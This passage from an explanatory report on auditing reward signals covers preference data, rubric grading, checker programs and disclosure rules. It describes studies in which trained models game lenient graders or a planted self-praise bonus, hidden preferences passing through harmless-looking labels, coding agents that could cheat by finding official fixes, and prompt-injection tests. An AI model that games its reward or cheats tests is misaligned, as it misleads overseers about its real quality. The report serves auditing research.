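Much less is public about closed models. Anthropic describes the data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as including "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet". The system card's contents list puts the sections on training and on crowd workers on the same page, so the account of the training process fills less than a page. That leaves little room to explain which stages used a reward model, a rubric or a direct preference loss. Anthropic does publish the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave.

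OpenAI's researchers have summarized two of its reward models as rubrics, and the company's account of the goblin habit describes the reward for one personality. These publications show that OpenAI uses learned rewards, but they don't disclose the full set of signals used to train any released model. Outsiders can't download either company's current reward models or preference data.

### Reading and searching preference pairs

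Preference pairs are the most direct record of what a DPO-trained model learned from. The pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning model are public, but at a minute each they would take one person about 3,300 hours to read, and many contain long chains of reasoning. A reviewer has to sample, search or count. In the audit for a hidden objective, searching led successful teams to the invented documents. Counting can show, for example, how often the preferred answer is longer or agrees with the user.

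These pairs also don't reflect any judge's opinion, since the winner always came from a large Qwen model and the loser from a small one. Ettinger and colleagues chose this design because training their model to imitate more of the larger model's answers made it worse, while training it to prefer those answers over poor ones made it better. If both Qwen models complied with a harmful request, the larger model's answer would still be labelled the winner.

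#### Training a reward model only for the audit

A reviewer can also train an explicit reward model on the preference pairs and run the usual tests on it. This audit model shows what one network learned from the data, but DPO never used its scores, so the audit model and the policy can have different flaws. An audit model trained on Olmo 3's pairs, for example, might mostly learn to recognize the style of a larger Qwen model.

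Because a reward model also reflects its base model, a reviewer should train several audit models from different base models and rely mainly on the findings they share. The reviewer should then compare those findings with the implicit reward and the policy's behaviour. If the audit models, the implicit reward and the policy all favour flattery, the policy probably learned it from the preference pairs. If only the audit models favour it, the policy may not have learned it, or the test answers may use wording that the implicit reward handles badly.

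The form of the audit model also matters. Gaebler and colleagues added gender bias to preference labels for a task in which a model recommends one of two jobs. Standard reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the policies trained with them, and those policies also showed it when recommending films. Rewards built from written criteria passed on very little of the bias. The criteria could measure whether a model treated men and women differently, but not which stereotype it followed, so the reward could hardly learn to prefer stereotyped answers.

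This protects a policy trained on the criteria-based reward. But it could mislead an audit, because a criteria-based model fitted to biased pairs might show no bias even though DPO on the same pairs had made the policy biased. A reviewer should include at least one ordinary reward model that can learn patterns nobody has named.

### Pairs that teach more than they show

Even a reviewer who read every pair could miss what they teach. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a judge could pass on a love of cats by choosing between lists of numbers. They used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge, and followed these steps:

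1. Ask the student to continue a short list of numbers, and collect five answers to each prompt.
2. Have the judge compute the probability of each answer twice, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction that it loves cats.
3. Make the answer whose log-probability rose most under the cat instruction the winner, and the one with the smallest rise or largest fall the loser.
4. Train the student on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO.
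5. Ask the student in 50 different ways to pick its favourite from five animals, and measure the probability of each option.

Another student was trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and a control student was trained on pairs that the judge had chosen without any bias. The experiment was repeated for lions and pandas. The table shows how often one student gave the target animal a higher probability than another.

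| Animal | Normal labels against control | Reversed labels against control | Normal against reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% | 82% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% | 96% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% | 52% |

The effect is large for cats and lions, and reversing the labels reversed its direction, so the labels must have carried the preference. Pandas show no clear effect. Magistrali and colleagues describe each label as a single bit of information, but the judge also chose which two of the five answers to use. The judge could pick a winner and a loser from five answers in 20 ways, so each pick could carry up to about 4.3 bits.

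The DPO formula suggests a reason for the effect, although Magistrali and colleagues leave the mechanism open. The judge's score was

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{biased}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{neutral}}(y\mid x)}$$

which has the form of an implicit reward with the neutral judge as the reference model. The student started as a copy of that neutral judge. One policy that ranks every pair correctly is therefore the judge with its cat instruction, and training may move the student towards that policy on other questions as well.

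The result is much weaker for the kind of judge that developers normally use, which states its choice in words. When the same Qwen model stated its choice between two answers, the student with normal labels scored higher than the student with reversed labels on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, and these effects go in the wrong direction. With a judge that had been both trained and instructed to love the animal, the figures were 2% for cats, 84% for lions and 62% for pandas.

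Repeating the process didn't reliably strengthen the effect. In a second round, it grew when the student imitated the winning answers, but shrank for all three animals with DPO. The experiment also used the same model as student and judge, which earlier work on hidden signals had found to be the most favourable case. Olmo 3 learned from another developer's models, so its risk may be smaller.

The experiment still shows that harmless-looking pairs don't guarantee harmless training. Nothing in a list of numbers would lead a reviewer to ask about cats. Comparing the student's answers to the animal questions before and after training would reveal the change, so a reviewer needs the trained model as well as the data. An explicit reward model trained on the number pairs might favour cats, but Magistrali and colleagues didn't test one.

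### Written criteria and the model that applies them

A rubric tells a reader what an answer has to do to earn reward. In the simplest case, each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, a grader sets $g_k$ to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for advising a visit to a doctor. An answer that does everything except list warning signs scores 0.7. Adding a list raises the score to 1, even if some of the signs are wrong, because the criterion requires only a list.

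Turning broad principles into criteria takes many decisions that a reviewer can check. About 60% of the criteria that Gaebler and colleagues drew from Claude's constitution concerned helpfulness and avoiding harm. They wrote separate criteria for feedback that is too harsh and too soft, so that a higher score on a criterion always means more of the same behaviour. They left most of the criteria out of their experiments, mainly because answers to their prompts rarely scored differently on them.

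Some criteria can't be judged from the answer alone. An answer that agrees with the user isn't necessarily sycophantic, so the grader for sycophancy also saw new answers to a version of the prompt without the user's opinion. The weights can also depend on which model applies the constitution. Gaebler and colleagues estimated starting weights from rankings that three language models had each produced using the same constitution. The incentive for sycophancy mentioned earlier came from Gemma's rankings, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. The weights from Qwen's rankings were close to neutral on sycophancy, and those from GPT-OSS's rankings penalized it.

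Gaebler and colleagues trained their models only to imitate the best of a fixed set of answers, so they didn't test what happens when a policy writes new answers during reinforcement learning and can search for weaknesses in the rubric or the grader.

#### Mistakes by the grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the grader had just started marking as met. Three leading models from different companies judged the same criteria, and the team measured the share, by weight, that all three rejected.

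| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15% to 21% | Stayed at 19% to 28% |

With the weak grader, a growing share of the apparent progress was false. On a separate medical benchmark, the model improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but far fewer of them. Both graders accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer never made, and accepted content that was only related to what the criterion asked for.

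A reviewer can't find these mistakes by reading the rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) kept the written criteria unchanged but secretly added a bonus for features such as particular words or self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers.

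Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. A reviewer who had only the rubric would have no reason to expect the drop.

#### Mistakes in the rubric

A better grader doesn't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader to the same model before training. The three leading models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

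A careful reader of the rubrics could have predicted some of this, because criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require it to be correct or to avoid something carried only 8.6%. Reviewers can see the incentive to write more before training starts, which is an advantage over both an ordinary reward model and DPO.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no outside judge. The trained policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the check measures how probable the same answers are without the rubric:

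$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,C)}\right]$$

Here $C$ is the rubric. If the policy has learned the rubric's criteria during training, removing the rubric should make little difference and $\Delta$ should be close to zero. In all four main training runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores. With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after that point. A reviewer with the rubrics, the saved checkpoints and their token probabilities could use $\Delta$ to find where training stopped helping. $\Delta$ can't reveal omissions from the rubric, because the outside judges used the same rubric.

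#### Attempts to make rubrics safer

Developers can repair the criteria, vary them or improve the grader. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flawed rubrics before reinforcement learning begins. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which omits a random part of the rubric at every training step so that the policy can't adapt to a fixed target. A reviewer would need a log of these omissions to reconstruct the reward at a particular step.

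*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its grader by rewarding it for matching the median score that several leading models give on each rubric criterion. This training doesn't check the grader's written reasoning, so a reviewer can't assume that a plausible explanation for a score is accurate.

Reinforcement learning trains the same DeepSeek-V4 network both to write answers and to grade them, so this arrangement shares a weakness with implicit rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that it gives robust scores with few human labels, but a reviewer would need a separate grader to notice if the network recommended a dangerous dose and then marked the answer correct.

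### Programs that check answers

A program is easier to inspect than a learned grader because a reviewer can read its code and get the same score every time. Olmo 3's math checker compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. Its code checker runs tests, and a third program checks whether an answer follows formatting instructions. These programs covered about 80% of the roughly 105,000 prompts for its reasoning model. The rest were general chat, and Ettinger and colleagues had to use a language model to grade those answers.

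Openness helps because the tests can be flawed as well as the checker. For several of Olmo 3's coding datasets, a language model rewrote the problems and wrote both solutions and tests. The team kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, then deleted the tests it had failed. Some of those tests may have been wrong, but others may have failed because the solution was wrong, and deleting them would leave a checker that accepts the error. A reviewer could look for such faults in the published data, but would struggle to trace them with only the finished model.

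*Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes coding agents that had to fix real software faults. An agent could have cheated by finding the official fix in the project's history, so NVIDIA deleted all later history from the test environment and blocked commands that could download it again. A reviewer can read the environment's code to check whether these measures work and what they miss.

Code can only check what its author has defined precisely. To train a specialist in safety, NVIDIA hid malicious instructions in documents that an agent had to read. The checker counted an attack as resisted if the agent didn't call the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen inputs. This rule is clear and repeatable, but an agent that called the tool with slightly different harmful inputs would apparently pass. The checker also can't detect whether the agent warned the user about the attack.

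### What rules and proposals ask developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, their main design choices and what the model is designed to optimize. They must also describe the type and origin of their training data and how they selected it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in 2025, includes a standard form for this information.

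These requirements cover training objectives and preference data in general terms, but they don't single out reward models. A developer could write that it trained the model on human preferences to make it more helpful, which describes RLHF and DPO equally well. The requirements also don't oblige the developer to publish the preference pairs or let outsiders score text. Regulators can request the full documentation, companies that build on the model receive a shorter version, and the public gets a summary of the training data.

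In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed that developers disclose how they chose and trained the people who gave feedback, how they fitted the reward model and handled disagreements, and how well the reward model performed in tests. Nathan Lambert, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Tom Zick also called for more openness about reward models in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), complaining that developers described these models as central to their results but published very little about them.

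The response to the two proposals has been voluntary and uneven. Lambert later led the work on RewardBench, which gave developers a reason to publish reward models, and NVIDIA now releases the grader used to train a leading open model. Casper also helped turn Claude's constitution into adjustable criteria. The EU's rules require less than either proposal would, and the leading closed developers haven't opened their reward models to public testing.

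Training has also changed since 2023, so a rule written only for reward models would miss much of current practice. To let a reviewer calculate the score that training would give to a new piece of text, a rule would have to ask for different things depending on the method:

| Training method | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | The reward model, or a way to get scores from it |
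| DPO | The trained policy, the reference model and $\beta$ |
| Rubrics | The criteria and weights, the grader and its instructions |
| Checking programs | The code, with its tests or reference answers |
| Copying a specialist | The specialist and the student's starting version |

Developers could provide most of this through controlled access instead of publishing it, as long as they keep the reference models and specialists after training ends.
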